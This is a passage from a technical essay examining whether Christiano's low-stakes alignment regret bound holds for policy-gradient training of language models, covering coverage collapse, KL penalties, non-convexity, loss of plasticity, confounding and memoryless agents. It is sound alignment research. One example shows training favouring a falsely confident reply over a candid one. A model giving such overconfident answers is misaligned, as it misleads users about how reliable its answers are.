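One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted a correct answer only if another model also judged the reasoning to be correct. On recent competition problems, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even at large k, where k is the number of attempts. The result depends on the model used as judge, but it weakens the case that training adds nothing.

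Another objection is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions. The trainers kept a KL penalty but regularly reset its reference policy, as Huang and colleagues recommend. On some puzzles the starting model failed at every attempt while the trained one succeeded, and the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, though, the trained model given many attempts could solve no more problems than the starting model, and sometimes fewer. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, likewise found that models gain some new correct answers through training but generally lose more.

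These findings can be reconciled. A model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1%, which is high enough for training to find the solution and reinforce it. So an apparently new ability may be a rare one that training made common. A model can also learn to combine short steps, each already fairly likely, into a long solution that it almost never produced before. The experiments used small models by the standards of 2026, and they don't set a limit on what longer training can find. But they show that a policy can stop producing good outputs that it rarely samples, even when the scores are correct.

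### When trying an output cannot be undone

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that real AI systems will not try every action at least once, because a system that did would soon destroy itself. He concludes that convergence theorems do not apply to real systems, so people cannot infer from them that reinforcement learning will find whatever gets the most reward. This is part of his wider argument about what trained systems come to value. Steve Byrnes makes the same point in the comments, where he says that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head. Since training samples from the model's own policy, the model's choices also affect what training explores.

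Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this conflict has no general solution. The example resembles the trap of Arora and colleagues, but with two actions and two possible worlds. In one world, the first action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the second leads to a reward of 0 at every later step. In the other world, the actions are swapped. If an agent doesn't know which world it is in, either action could leave it with no reward from then on.

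One weaker requirement is that the agent's choices become optimal in the long run. But to meet this requirement in every possible world, an agent has to investigate the traps too, since any of them might hide something valuable. Once it is in a trap, all its remaining actions are equally bad, so any of them counts as optimal. Leike sums this up: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

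A more cautious agent could weigh the expected benefit of each experiment against its risk. Leike shows that such an agent may never correct its mistaken initial beliefs. If it is convinced enough that any departure from its habits leads to disaster, and those habits bring it some reward, it will never try anything else, even in a safe world.

Leike proves that if the world is recoverable, long-run optimality implies regret that grows more slowly than T, though not at any particular rate. The proof also requires some conditions on how the agent weights future rewards. To define recoverability, suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible up to step t, another behaves optimally, and both behave optimally from then on. In a recoverable world, the difference in how well they can do after step t shrinks to zero as t grows.

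Christiano's assumption of low stakes differs from recoverability in Leike's sense. Suppose every careless output permanently destroys one tree in a forest of a million. No single output matters much, so the stakes are low, and training can correct the model after a few losses. But a model that stayed careless would eventually destroy the whole forest, so the world is not recoverable.

When stakes are higher, exact scores come too late in Christiano's procedure to prevent a disaster. If developers had the scores before an output took effect, they could block dangerous outputs and still train the model on their scores. Leike's agent has to try an action to learn its consequences, but developers could sample many outputs, score them all and let only a harmless one take effect. This would work only if producing and scoring an output had no effects of their own, and if sampling turned up the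 dangerous outputs before the model produced one in use.

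## Neural networks: when the loss is not convex

Christiano admitted that his bound is hard to prove for neural networks, because their losses are not convex. He gave two reasons to expect something similar anyway. First, if gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, it holds back aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Second, anyone who proposes an alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and a regret bound needs little more than that. He called the argument heuristic. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it, and he was prepared to change his mind if new evidence contradicted it.

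Comparing the model with the best one that training can find weakens the guarantee. If training could never find an aligned model, even a model that matched the best findable one would be misaligned. How useful the bound is therefore depends on what gradient descent finds and how long it takes.

### What takes the place of convexity

In the convex proof, the shortfall against the comparator is at most D times the length of the gradient, so training slows down only when there is little left to gain. Analyses of REINFORCE have to use a weaker inequality, which Huang and colleagues give in a general form. For one input with a single best output y*, it becomes

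`J* − J(π) ≤ c |∇J(π)| / π(y*)`

where J* is the highest possible expected utility and c is a constant. The gradient can now be tiny a long way from the optimum, if the policy rarely produces the best output. In the earlier two-output example, the gradient was only about 0.001 when the better output had a probability of 0.001.

This is still enough to prove that training succeeds eventually in the tabular case, where the policy has a separate logit for every output in every state. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) credit Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan with proving that such a policy reaches the best possible value in the limit if training uses exact gradients. Mei and co-authors showed in 2020 that the shortfall after t updates falls as 1/t. Liu, Chen and Wei (2023) note in *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient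 under Hadamard Parameterization* that the method cannot do better in general at a constant learning rate. Adding an entropy bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but the resulting policy no longer maximises the original reward.

The two-output example shows where the 1/t comes from. Suppose the worse output has a small probability δ. An update with learning rate η widens the gap between the logits by about 2ηδ, which lowers δ by about 2ηδ². So 1/δ grows by about 2η with each update, and after t updates δ is about 1/(2ηt).

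A shortfall that shrinks as 1/t adds little to the total loss in the long run, but the constant can be very large. Mei and co-authors' bound is proportional to 1/p², where p is the lowest probability that the policy gives an optimal action at any time during training. If p is 0.1, this factor is 100, and if p is one in a million, it is 10^12. Their theorem does not limit how low p can go.

### Exponential delays in long tasks

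Li and colleagues constructed a task in which it goes very low. The task is a chain of states with at most three actions in each. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and lose value by a factor γ with every step of delay, so the agent in effect looks 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, or 25 steps if γ is 0.96. The conditions are favourable: all actions start out equally likely, training starts equally often in every state, and the gradients are exact. Even so, to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, the policy gradient needs at least

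`(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))`

updates, where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The delay grows along the chain. The best action in a state gives a higher return only once the policy has learned to act well in other states, and by then training has made that action rare. If one state takes N updates to learn, the state two places further along takes roughly N^1.5. If the first takes 1,000 updates, every second state after it takes about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. The natural policy gradient avoids this delay when it has exact values. Ignoring constants, it would need about 9,000 updates for a shortfall of 0.07 and a horizon of 25 steps, however many states there are. But Mei and colleagues showed that it can settle permanently on a worse output when it relies on samples.

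Exact utilities should remove the delay, as they do for the 20-step lock, because each state becomes a separate problem with fixed scores. The gradient for an output's logit is then π(y)(U(y) − J), where J is the expected utility. If all outputs start equally likely, the best one has the largest gradient, so it remains the most likely after every update, and with three outputs its probability never falls below one third.

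This argument does not apply to a language model, which has strong preferences before reinforcement learning begins.

### How the best output can disappear while reward rises

Huang and colleagues study training that starts from a capable pretrained model, called the base model. They measure coverage by the average number of samples a policy needs to produce an optimal output, so lower is better. For an input with one best output y*, this number is 1/π(y*), where π(y*) is the probability that the policy produces y*.

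Their example has one input and a target shortfall ε of at most 1/64:

- The best output is worth 1, and the base model gives it a probability of 1/6.
- The second-best output is worth 1 − 3ε and has a probability of 1/3.
- About 1/ε useless outputs are worth 0 and share the remaining probability of 1/2 equally.

With a coverage cost of 6, the problem is easy for anyone who can score outputs. Developers could draw 38 outputs from the base model and keep the highest-scoring one, which would be the best possible output 99.9% of the time.

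The same problem is extremely hard for REINFORCE, even with exact gradients. At the start, the expected utility is about 0.5, so the gradient is about 1/6 × 0.5, or 0.08, for the best output's logit and about 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.17, for the second-best output's logit. The second-best output's logit rises twice as fast because that output is twice as likely, and its lead grows faster as its probability increases.

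A simplified calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that ε is so small that both good outputs are worth about 1 and the logits of the useless outputs hardly move. The probabilities then pass through these values:

| Best output | Second-best output | Useless outputs together | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.114 | 0.682 | 0.205 | 0.80 |
| 0.019 | 0.953 | 0.029 | 0.97 |
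| 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

The best output's probability settles at about two thirds of the useless outputs' combined probability, so training removes the best output along with the useless ones. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Someone who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

The small advantage of 3ε does eventually decide the outcome, but the gradient for the best output is proportional to its own probability, so the recovery is very slow. Huang and colleagues prove that before the policy can reach a shortfall of ε and stay there, its coverage cost must rise to between `e^(1/(4√ε))/7` and `3e^(1/(4√ε))`. The theorem covers tabular softmax policies with any constant learning rate α up to 1/5, with or without a KL penalty towards the base model. The number of updates is at least

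`e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε)`

For ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.2, the coverage cost rises from 6 to at least 10 billion, and training takes at least 57 billion updates. Without the penalty, a stronger version of the theorem gives about 10^270. The theorem's lower bound is weak at moderate accuracy. For ε = 0.01, the bound on the coverage cost is below 2, which is less than the starting value of 6.

The loss per step is also small: a policy stuck on the second-best output at ε = 0.0001 loses 0.0003 per step, or about 300 units over a million steps, which is well below √T. Over 57 billion steps, however, it loses more than 5.7 million units, while √T is only about 239,000. As ε shrinks, the ratio of the total loss to √T grows without limit. So no single constant can make Christiano's bound hold for REINFORCE on all problems of this kind, even with exact utilities and exact gradients.

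### Why a fixed KL penalty does not help

A KL penalty towards the base model should protect outputs that the base model favours, because it works like a bonus for outputs that have become rarer. With a penalty of strength β, an output that has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability gains a bonus of about 6.9β.

But a strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the base model. Huang and colleagues show that keeping the final shortfall to at most ε requires a β of at most about 2.2ε. At ε = 0.0001, the bonus for an output whose probability has dropped a thousandfold is therefore at most 0.0015, and the update multiplies that bonus by the output's small probability. So the penalty noticeably pushes the best output's probability back up only after it has collapsed.

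Their remedy is to move the reference policy:

1. Set the reference to the current policy.
2. Train for a while on expected utility minus a strong KL penalty towards this reference.
3. Go back to step 1.

If step 2 reached its optimum every time, each round would be one Hedge update with a learning rate of 1/β. The best output's probability would then grow relative to every other output's in every round, however rare the best output is. After n rounds, the shortfall would be at most β log(C)/n, where C is the base model's coverage coefficient. With C = 6 and β = 1, about 18,000 rounds would be enough to reduce it to 0.0001.

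Real training only approximates these optima, and errors build up from round to round. Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same bound if the policy after each round is close enough to the optimum for that round. For 18,000 rounds, the KL divergence between the two can be at most about 10^−12. Under this condition, on at least 85% of inputs, the policy's probability of an optimal output also stays at least half the base model's throughout training.

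For policies whose logits are linear in the parameters, with utilities linear in the same features, they also bound the total number of updates and samples, which grows roughly as C/ε³ instead of exponentially. At ε = 0.0001 this is no practical advantage, since 1/ε³ is 10^12, more than the 57 billion updates in the lower bound for REINFORCE with a penalty. At ε = 0.00001, 1/ε³ is 10^15 and the lower bound is more than 10^34.

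An experiment with larger differences in utility gives a better idea of how fast training is in practice. The best output was worth 1, the second-best 0.8, and each of 100 others 0. The base model gave the best output a probability of 1/16, and all runs used exact gradients. REINFORCE with a fixed reference first reached an expected utility of 0.99 after 7,364 updates. Resetting the reference every 100 updates cut this to 2,911, and resetting it every 10 cut it to 520. A policy stuck on the second-best output loses 0.2 per step, so about 430 steps there lose more than √T for the full run of T = 7,364 steps, which is about 86.

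Some developers, including DeepSeek in training R1, already reset the reference, while others use no KL penalty at all. Huang and colleagues also suggest that developers should optimise more thoroughly between resets than the usual one to four gradient steps allow.

### Changing the loss instead

Christiano's procedure uses expected utility as the objective, but other losses can lead to the same policy. For any two outputs y and y′, the ideal policy π after one round from π_t satisfies

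`β [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′))] = U(y) − U(y′)`

Developers can therefore sample pairs of outputs and train the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. If the logits are linear in the parameters, the left-hand side is linear too, because the normalising factors cancel, and the squared loss is convex. For such policies, the non-convexity comes from using expected utility as the loss, not from the policy itself.

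Huang and colleagues prove that this method, a variant of the REBEL algorithm, also needs a number of steps that grows only as C/ε³. The Kimi language models use a related squared loss, which is convex under the same assumption. In a full neural network, the logits are complicated functions of the parameters, so even the squared loss is not convex.

### Outputs and inputs that share parameters

A network computes all its logits from the same parameters. Christiano's bound relies on these shared parameters to spread learning to outputs that training has not sampled, but sharing them can also stop training from ever reaching the best output.

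Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, study policies for a single input with exact gradients. Each output has fixed features, and its logit is the dot product of these features with the parameter vector θ. In one of their examples, there are three outputs:

| Output | Utility | Features |
|---|---|---|
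| Best | 12 | (8, 0) |
| Middle | 8 | (2, 5) |
| Worst | 4 | (2, 1) |

Each utility is exactly 1.5 times the first feature plus the second, so a policy with θ set to a large multiple of (1.5, 1) almost always chooses the best output. But Lin and colleagues prove that from some starting points, training never reaches such a policy at any learning rate.

Suppose θ starts at (−3, −1.2). The policy then nearly always gives the worst output, and the best output is much rarer than the middle one. The gradient points from the features of the worst output towards those of the middle one, in the direction (0, 4). Training therefore raises the second component of θ, which raises the logit of the middle output most, that of the worst output a little and that of the best output not at all. As the middle output becomes more likely, the best output becomes rarer even relative to the worst. Training keeps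 raising the second component because doing so further reduces the probability of the worst output.

In a similar example with features (8, 0), (4, 2) and (2, 0) and utilities of 12, 8 and 3, training succeeds from every starting point. Shifting probability from the worst output to the middle one also makes the best output more likely relative to the worst. Lin and colleagues turn this into a condition on the features and prove that, when it holds, the shortfall shrinks as 1/t. Training also succeeds in an example where the features reproduce the utilities badly, so how accurately they can do so does not predict success.

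Sharing parameters between inputs can have a similar effect, which Huang and colleagues list as a separate source of slow learning. For example, a policy may give either a good or a bad reply to each of two kinds of request, A and B. The good reply's logit exceeds the bad reply's by θ₁ on A requests and by θ₂ − θ₁ on B requests. With θ₁ = 7 and θ₂ = 14, the policy gives the good reply 99.9% of the time on both kinds.

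Suppose both parameters start at 0 and training uses only requests of kind A until θ₁ reaches 7. The probability of the good reply to B falls from 0.5 to 0.001, although training has included no requests of kind B. If the requests then switch to kind B, training with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1 takes about 550 updates to return this probability to 0.5. Over those updates, the probability of the good reply to A falls from 0.999 to 0.97.

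More optimistic results exist for very wide networks. *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the natural policy gradient converges to a global optimum, and the shortfall after T updates shrinks as 1/√T. The ordinary policy gradient converges to a point where the gradient is zero, and every such point is a global optimum under further conditions on what the networks can represent. If the shortfall were 1/√t at every step t, the total loss over T steps would be about 2√T, as Christiano hoped. But the proofs are for one fixed task, whereas the inputs in Christiano's model keep changing.

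### Learning after the inputs change

Christiano relied on retraining to adapt a model when its inputs change, and the convex theorem implies that the average extra loss per change shrinks as training continues. If D and G are 1 and the inputs change every 1,000 steps, each change adds at most 1 unit of loss on average over a million steps, and at most 0.1 units over 100 million.

Neural networks can become worse at learning new things after long training. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and distinguish it from forgetting what the network learned earlier. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) traces reports of it back more than two decades. In 2024, Dohare and co-authors used artificial tasks made from images of handwritten digits to show that loss of plasticity tends to appear after long training on changing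 data, and earlier in smaller networks.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the parameters that represent individual tokens. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese remained new to the main model. They also reset the optimiser before each language, so any decline had to come from the network's parameters.

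All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest started to decline right after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens. Larger models benefited from the other languages at first, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% on the measure of learning speed before it declined. Larger models can train for longer before they decline, but the increase is less than proportional to their size.

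Models trained on a constant mixture of languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. The researchers linked the loss to changes in the networks, such as growing parameters and inactive units, but found no single cause.

This is evidence against assuming that a network can keep adapting as easily forever as it does at first. It is weaker evidence about the systems Christiano had in mind, because these models learned to predict text without reinforcement learning and are tiny by 2026 standards. Earlier work on models with more than a billion parameters covered only eight tasks, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think may be too few to reveal the problem.

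Developers could avoid the problem by regularly training a fresh network on all the data so far. That would take longer than updating the existing one, so it would raise the latency k and therefore the bound on total loss.

### Whether the failures affect aligned and unaligned models alike

Christiano's first reason for optimism was that failures of optimisation hold back aligned and unaligned models alike. The theorems above show that the result of training depends on what the base model already does, how the network represents its outputs, and which inputs come first. Any of these could favour one kind of behaviour over another. However, the theorems are not about alignment, so they do not show that gradient descent is biased against it.

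Suppose the best reply to a question gives an answer and admits that it may be wrong, while the second-best gives the same answer with false confidence. If the base model gives the confident reply twice as often, REINFORCE can eliminate the candid one through coverage collapse. An aligned model with the same knowledge would still give the candid reply, so the whole difference in utility between the two replies counts as regret. If the candid reply had been more common at the start, the same process would have favoured it.

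Whether training can find a model depends on how long it runs, so the choice of comparator is still ambiguous even if we exclude aligned models that training cannot find. In Huang and colleagues' example, the policy reaches the best output in the limit. If we only consider models that training can find within a million updates, the comparator gives the second-best output and the regret is small. If training can run indefinitely, the comparator gives the best output and the regret exceeds the bound.

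Loss of plasticity seems more neutral, since it slows all learning. Even so, it could set an unaligned model back more. Aligned and unaligned models both have to learn the skills that new inputs require, but an unaligned model also has to unlearn any harmful behaviour those inputs bring out, and that behaviour lasts longer when the model learns slowly.

Christiano's other reason, that an alignment method must already explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find, is more convincing. But it doesn't specify what "harder to find" means, and a good starting point is not enough for REINFORCE, which can still be exponentially delayed with a coverage cost of 6. With reference resets, the amount of training needed depends on how often the base model produces an optimal output, at least for linear policies. Developers with exact utilities could estimate this frequency before training by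 sampling from the base model, if they could recognise an optimal output. For full neural networks, nobody has proved that this frequency is enough to predict how much training is needed.

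## What the policy sees and what the score holds fixed

When two outputs get different scores, the difference should come from the outputs themselves, not from the situations in which the model tends to choose them. *Low stakes alignment* therefore defines each utility as an expectation "given the state of the world before the system chooses". Without this condition, training can make a model worse even if every recorded utility is correct.

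Suppose a model decides which patients to treat. Half of them have a severe illness and half a mild one, with these utilities:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 4 | 2 |
| Mild | 8 | 9 |

The best rule treats only the severe patients and averages 6.5. Suppose the model is already close to it, treating 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, for an average of 6.35. Nine in ten treated patients are then severe, so the treated average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4. Nine in ten untreated patients are mild, so the untreated average 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3. If each output were scored by the average utility that follows it, treatment would look worse by 3.9, and training would lead the model to treat no one. The average would fall to 5.5, lower than the 6 from treating everyone.

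Statisticians call this error confounding. Severity affects both the choice and the result, so treatment is correlated with bad results that it did not cause. Holding the state of the world fixed removes the error, because the scores then compare treating a patient with not treating the same patient. Treatment scores 2 higher than no treatment for a severe patient and 1 lower for a mild one.

The score also has to account for everything useful that the model can see. Suppose a scorer avoided confounding by scoring treatment as if a coin toss had decided it, but ignored severity. Every patient would score 6 with treatment and 5.5 without. A model that could see severity would learn from these scores to treat everyone, and would lose 0.5 per patient compared with the best rule.

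### Fresh samples and reused data

Now suppose the policy cannot see severity and treats each patient with probability p. The random draw is independent of the patient, so half of the treated patients are severe cases, whatever p is. Treated patients average 6 and untreated ones 5.5, which are the true effects of treating everyone and treating no one. REINFORCE is right on average here, even if nobody has considered severity as a possible confounder. It is also right for a policy that sees severity, because it applies each score only at the input where the policy drew the output.

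Reusing old data can bring the error back. Suppose developers train the policy that cannot see severity on records from the earlier model, which could. The choices in those records reflect severity. Treated patients average 4.4 and untreated ones 8.3, so training would favour no treatment, even if each score is exact for its patient.

Developers with exact utilities could fix this by scoring both options for every recorded patient. Treatment then comes out ahead by 0.5 on average, as it should. They could also divide each recorded score by the probability that the earlier model gave to its choice for that patient. For treatment this gives

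`½ × (0.9 × 4/0.9) + ½ × (0.1 × 8/0.1) = 6`

The division must use the probabilities for each patient. The earlier model treated half of all patients, and dividing by that overall rate gives 4.4 again. Similarly, if developers generate answers with a hint in the prompt and then train the model without it, the old probabilities in PPO's ratios must be computed with the hint.

Records of human decisions rarely include such probabilities. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the example of hospital patients who move to comfort care. Doctors withdraw treatment from these patients for reasons that the data may omit, so a policy trained on the records can learn to withdraw treatment from other patients. Liao and colleagues also mention that drivers brake more in bad conditions, which cause accidents, so braking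 can appear dangerous.

Even if the missing facts cannot be recovered, the data may limit how good each option could be. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train on the worst case that fits the data. In the patient example, suppose we know only that utilities lie between 2 and 9. The half who got treatment averaged 4.4, and treatment could have given the other half anything from 2 to 9. Treating everyone is therefore worth between 3.2 and 6.7, and by the same calculation, treating no one is worth between 5.15 and 8.65. The ranges contain the true values, 6 and 5.5, but they overlap, so we cannot tell from the records which option is better. A learner that maximised the worst case would treat no one, which is the wrong choice, though it is worth at least 5.15, as the learner calculated. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes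 how to narrow such ranges by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden factors can affect the choices and results.

The hidden factor in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a doctor's intuition, which medical charts don't record. Li and his co-authors built a cleaner test from the video game Pong. A strong player that saw the whole screen provided the demonstrations, but the learner couldn't see the opponent or the score. The strong player tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better to the learner than they were. Standard learners trained on these demonstrations never became effective.

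A learner that played the masked game itself, without demonstrations, also failed to become effective, although the confounded demonstrations made learning worse. Fresh sampling removes the bias, but the policy still cannot see where the opponent is. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) likewise reports that good demonstrations do not make standard methods effective when the learner cannot observe key factors.

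### When the scorer knows more than the policy

Exact utilities depend on the whole state of the world, most of which the policy never sees. This does not bias training. Let x be the policy's input, s the hidden facts, and Ū(x, y) the average of U(s, y) over the hidden facts that are possible given x. Since the policy draws y without seeing s, the average REINFORCE update is

`Σ P(s|x) Σ π(y|x) U(s, y) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ Ū(x, y) ∇π(y|x)`

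where the sums run over hidden facts and outputs. Training therefore raises the average utility given what the policy sees. For the policy that cannot see severity, the best possible result is to treat everyone and get 6.

For Christiano's bound to hold, "as capable" has to include the comparator M* having the same inputs and memory as the model. If M* could see severity, it would get 6.5, and the model would lose 0.5 per patient relative to it. Over 10,000 patients that is 5,000 units, while √T is only 100. No training method can remove this loss, because the model's input doesn't include severity.

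A better-informed M* would also distort the scores, because exact utilities are calculated as if M* takes over at the next step. Suppose a model has to delete one of two files and cannot determine which one the user needs. Keeping the right file is worth 1 and keeping the wrong one is worth 0. The model can guess, or it can ask first, which subtracts 0.1.

| | M* already knows the right file | M* knows only what the model knows |
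|---|---|---|
| Utility of asking | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Utility of not asking | 1 | 0.5 |

With the better-informed M*, training teaches the model not to ask, so it has to guess and averages 0.5 instead of 0.9. The same problem arises in Ross and Bagnell's narrow road example, except that the learner there lacks skill rather than knowledge.

Memory matters as much as the current input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have stored something that distinguishes them. A model that cannot store this information therefore cannot match a comparator that does. For example, suppose an agent always reaches this point, a wrong action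 loses 1, and later rewards are barely discounted. If the agent's expected loss is at most 0.1 in each environment, someone who read its memory at that point could tell the environments apart about 90% of the time.

### Scoring outputs and copying them

Information hidden from the policy does no harm in a score, but it can undermine training that copies a teacher with access to it. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same language model with extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The teacher recovered a correct answer from partial solutions that had gone wrong 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student, which did not see the reference. But a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities can at best match their average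 over all the references that fit what the student sees.

*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones in which every digit is the same. The teacher sees a random digit that the student cannot see, and repeats it throughout, so it always succeeds. In the student's own attempts, the earlier digits are unrelated to the hidden one, so on average the teacher always recommends zero and one equally. Copying the teacher therefore doesn't change a student that starts by choosing digits at random. With 20 digits, that student succeeds about once in 500,000 attempts.

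Exact utilities would solve this task. After the first digit, repeating it would score 1 and changing it would score 0, since M* would finish the string correctly. The student can see its own first digit, so it could learn to repeat that digit.

Copying works better when the student can infer what the teacher knew. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes a driving system whose teacher saw the exact layout of the scene. The student learned successfully from camera images because they contained enough information to recover that layout.

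### Critics that see the state but not the history

Without exact utilities, developers often train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward will follow from a given situation. They can use its prediction as a baseline, or substitute it for later rewards so that training can proceed before those rewards arrive. In simulations, they can give the critic the full state, including facts hidden from the policy.

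Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that this can bias training if the critic sees only the state while the policy depends on the agent's full history of observations and actions. In one of their test tasks, an agent comes to a fork where one path leads to heaven and the other to hell, and it can visit a priest beforehand to learn which is which. If heaven is worth 1 and hell −1, an agent at the fork can expect 1 if it has visited the priest and 0 if it has not.

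The agent's position and the location of heaven are the same whether or not the agent has visited the priest, so a critic that receives only these inputs must give both cases the same value. If half of the agents at the fork have visited the priest, that value is about 0.5. The visit then appears to gain nothing, and any reward lost to the detour makes visiting look worse than not visiting.

Baisero and Amato prove that the value of a history generally differs from the average value of the states the agent could be in, given that history. If the policy has memory, a state may not have a single value, because its value depends on which histories led to it, and the mix of those histories can change over time. Neither problem arises if each observation reveals the full state and the policy uses only the latest observation.

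The bias arises when the critic's prediction replaces later rewards. Subtracting a state-only value only as a baseline would add no bias, because the policy samples its output without access to the hidden state. The algorithm that Baisero and Amato analyse uses the critic both as a baseline and to replace later rewards.

The experiments compared critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each method. The state-only critic did well on one task, failed completely on four, settled slowly on poor behaviour on two, and became unstable on the last. A critic given both the history and the state was among the best on every task and the only one that learned to solve the two heaven-and-hell tasks.

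Similar problems occur when several agents learn together. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that state-based critics can bias the gradient, although researchers often assume these critics can only help. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives the example of agents facing two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. With a state-only critic, the agents learn to open a door without knowing which one is safe.

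Later work supports giving the critic both kinds of information. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) proves that a critic that sees the state and the agent's memory avoids errors that arise when one memory fits several situations. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the critic can use any extra signal about the state without biasing the gradient, as long as it also sees the history. The signal could even be the action that a fully informed expert would take, although a policy trained to copy that action might do badly.

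Exact utilities avoid the bias if the "state of the world" includes the model's memory. M*'s next actions depend on its memory, so the utility of reaching the fork depends on whether M* has visited the priest. A scorer based only on the outside world would have the same bias as the state-only critic.

### The forgetful driver

A policy without memory can get stuck even when its gradient is exactly right. Suppose a driver passes two junctions that look identical, and cannot remember at the second whether there was a first. Exiting at the first junction pays 1, exiting at the second pays 0, and continuing at both pays 2. Since the driver cannot tell the junctions apart, the probability of continuing, p, must be the same at both. The expected utility is

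`(1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p²`

Always continuing is the best policy and gives 2. But the slope of this expression is 4p − 1, which is negative when p is below ¼. Gradient ascent from any such starting point lowers p to 0, where the driver always exits and gets 1. This driver has no reason to change just one choice, because continuing at the first junction would lead to an exit at the second, which gives 0.

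Expected utility is not linear in p here, because the return for continuing at the first junction also depends on p. Sampling noise may occasionally push p above ¼, but when p is below ¼, the average update moves it in the wrong direction.

Exact utilities correct the direction. An aligned driver with the same poor memory would always continue. At the first junction, continuing is therefore worth 2 and exiting 1. At the second, which the driver reaches with probability p, continuing is worth 2 and exiting 0. The total advantage of continuing is 1 + 2p, which is positive for every p:

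| p | Expected utility | Advantage of continuing, from returns | Advantage of continuing, from exact utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns agree at p = 1, where the driver's own later choices are the same as M*'s.

This follows from the telescoping sum. The driver's regret is 2 − (1 − p + 2p²), which equals (1 − p)(1 + 2p). The first factor is the distance between the driver's policy and M*'s, and the second is the advantage of continuing, so if there is any regret, the advantage must be positive. The same reasoning applies to any policy that bases its choices on the same observations as M*. When such a policy does worse than M*, moving its probabilities towards M*'s raises the average score in the situations it currently reaches. A network with shared parameters could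 still fail to make that move, for the reasons Lin and colleagues found.

The argument also covers cases in which the best policy is random. In the usual version of the puzzle, exiting first has utility 0, exiting second has utility 4 and continuing twice has utility 1. The expected utility is 4p − 3p², so the best policy continues with probability ⅔. If M* continues with that probability, continuing at the first junction is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, and exiting is worth 0. At the second junction, which the policy reaches with probability p, continuing is worth 3 less than exiting. The total advantage of continuing is therefore 2 − 3p, so training raises p when it is below ⅔ and lowers it when it is above.

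Calculating these scores requires knowing what M* would do, which is hard to find out for forgetful agents in general. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method for all cases is known and probably none exists. It is still NP-hard to decide whether some policy can reach a given expected utility or every policy falls short of it by some fixed small amount.

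### A condition that several policies can meet

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved a general result about agents like the driver. In her memoryless environments, an agent acts repeatedly but sees only its current observation, and the expected number of steps is finite. A policy is locally optimal if no other action would do better than those it might take after each observation, assuming the agent follows the policy at all other times. Since several states can produce the same observation, the calculation weights each state by how often the agent expects to be in it.

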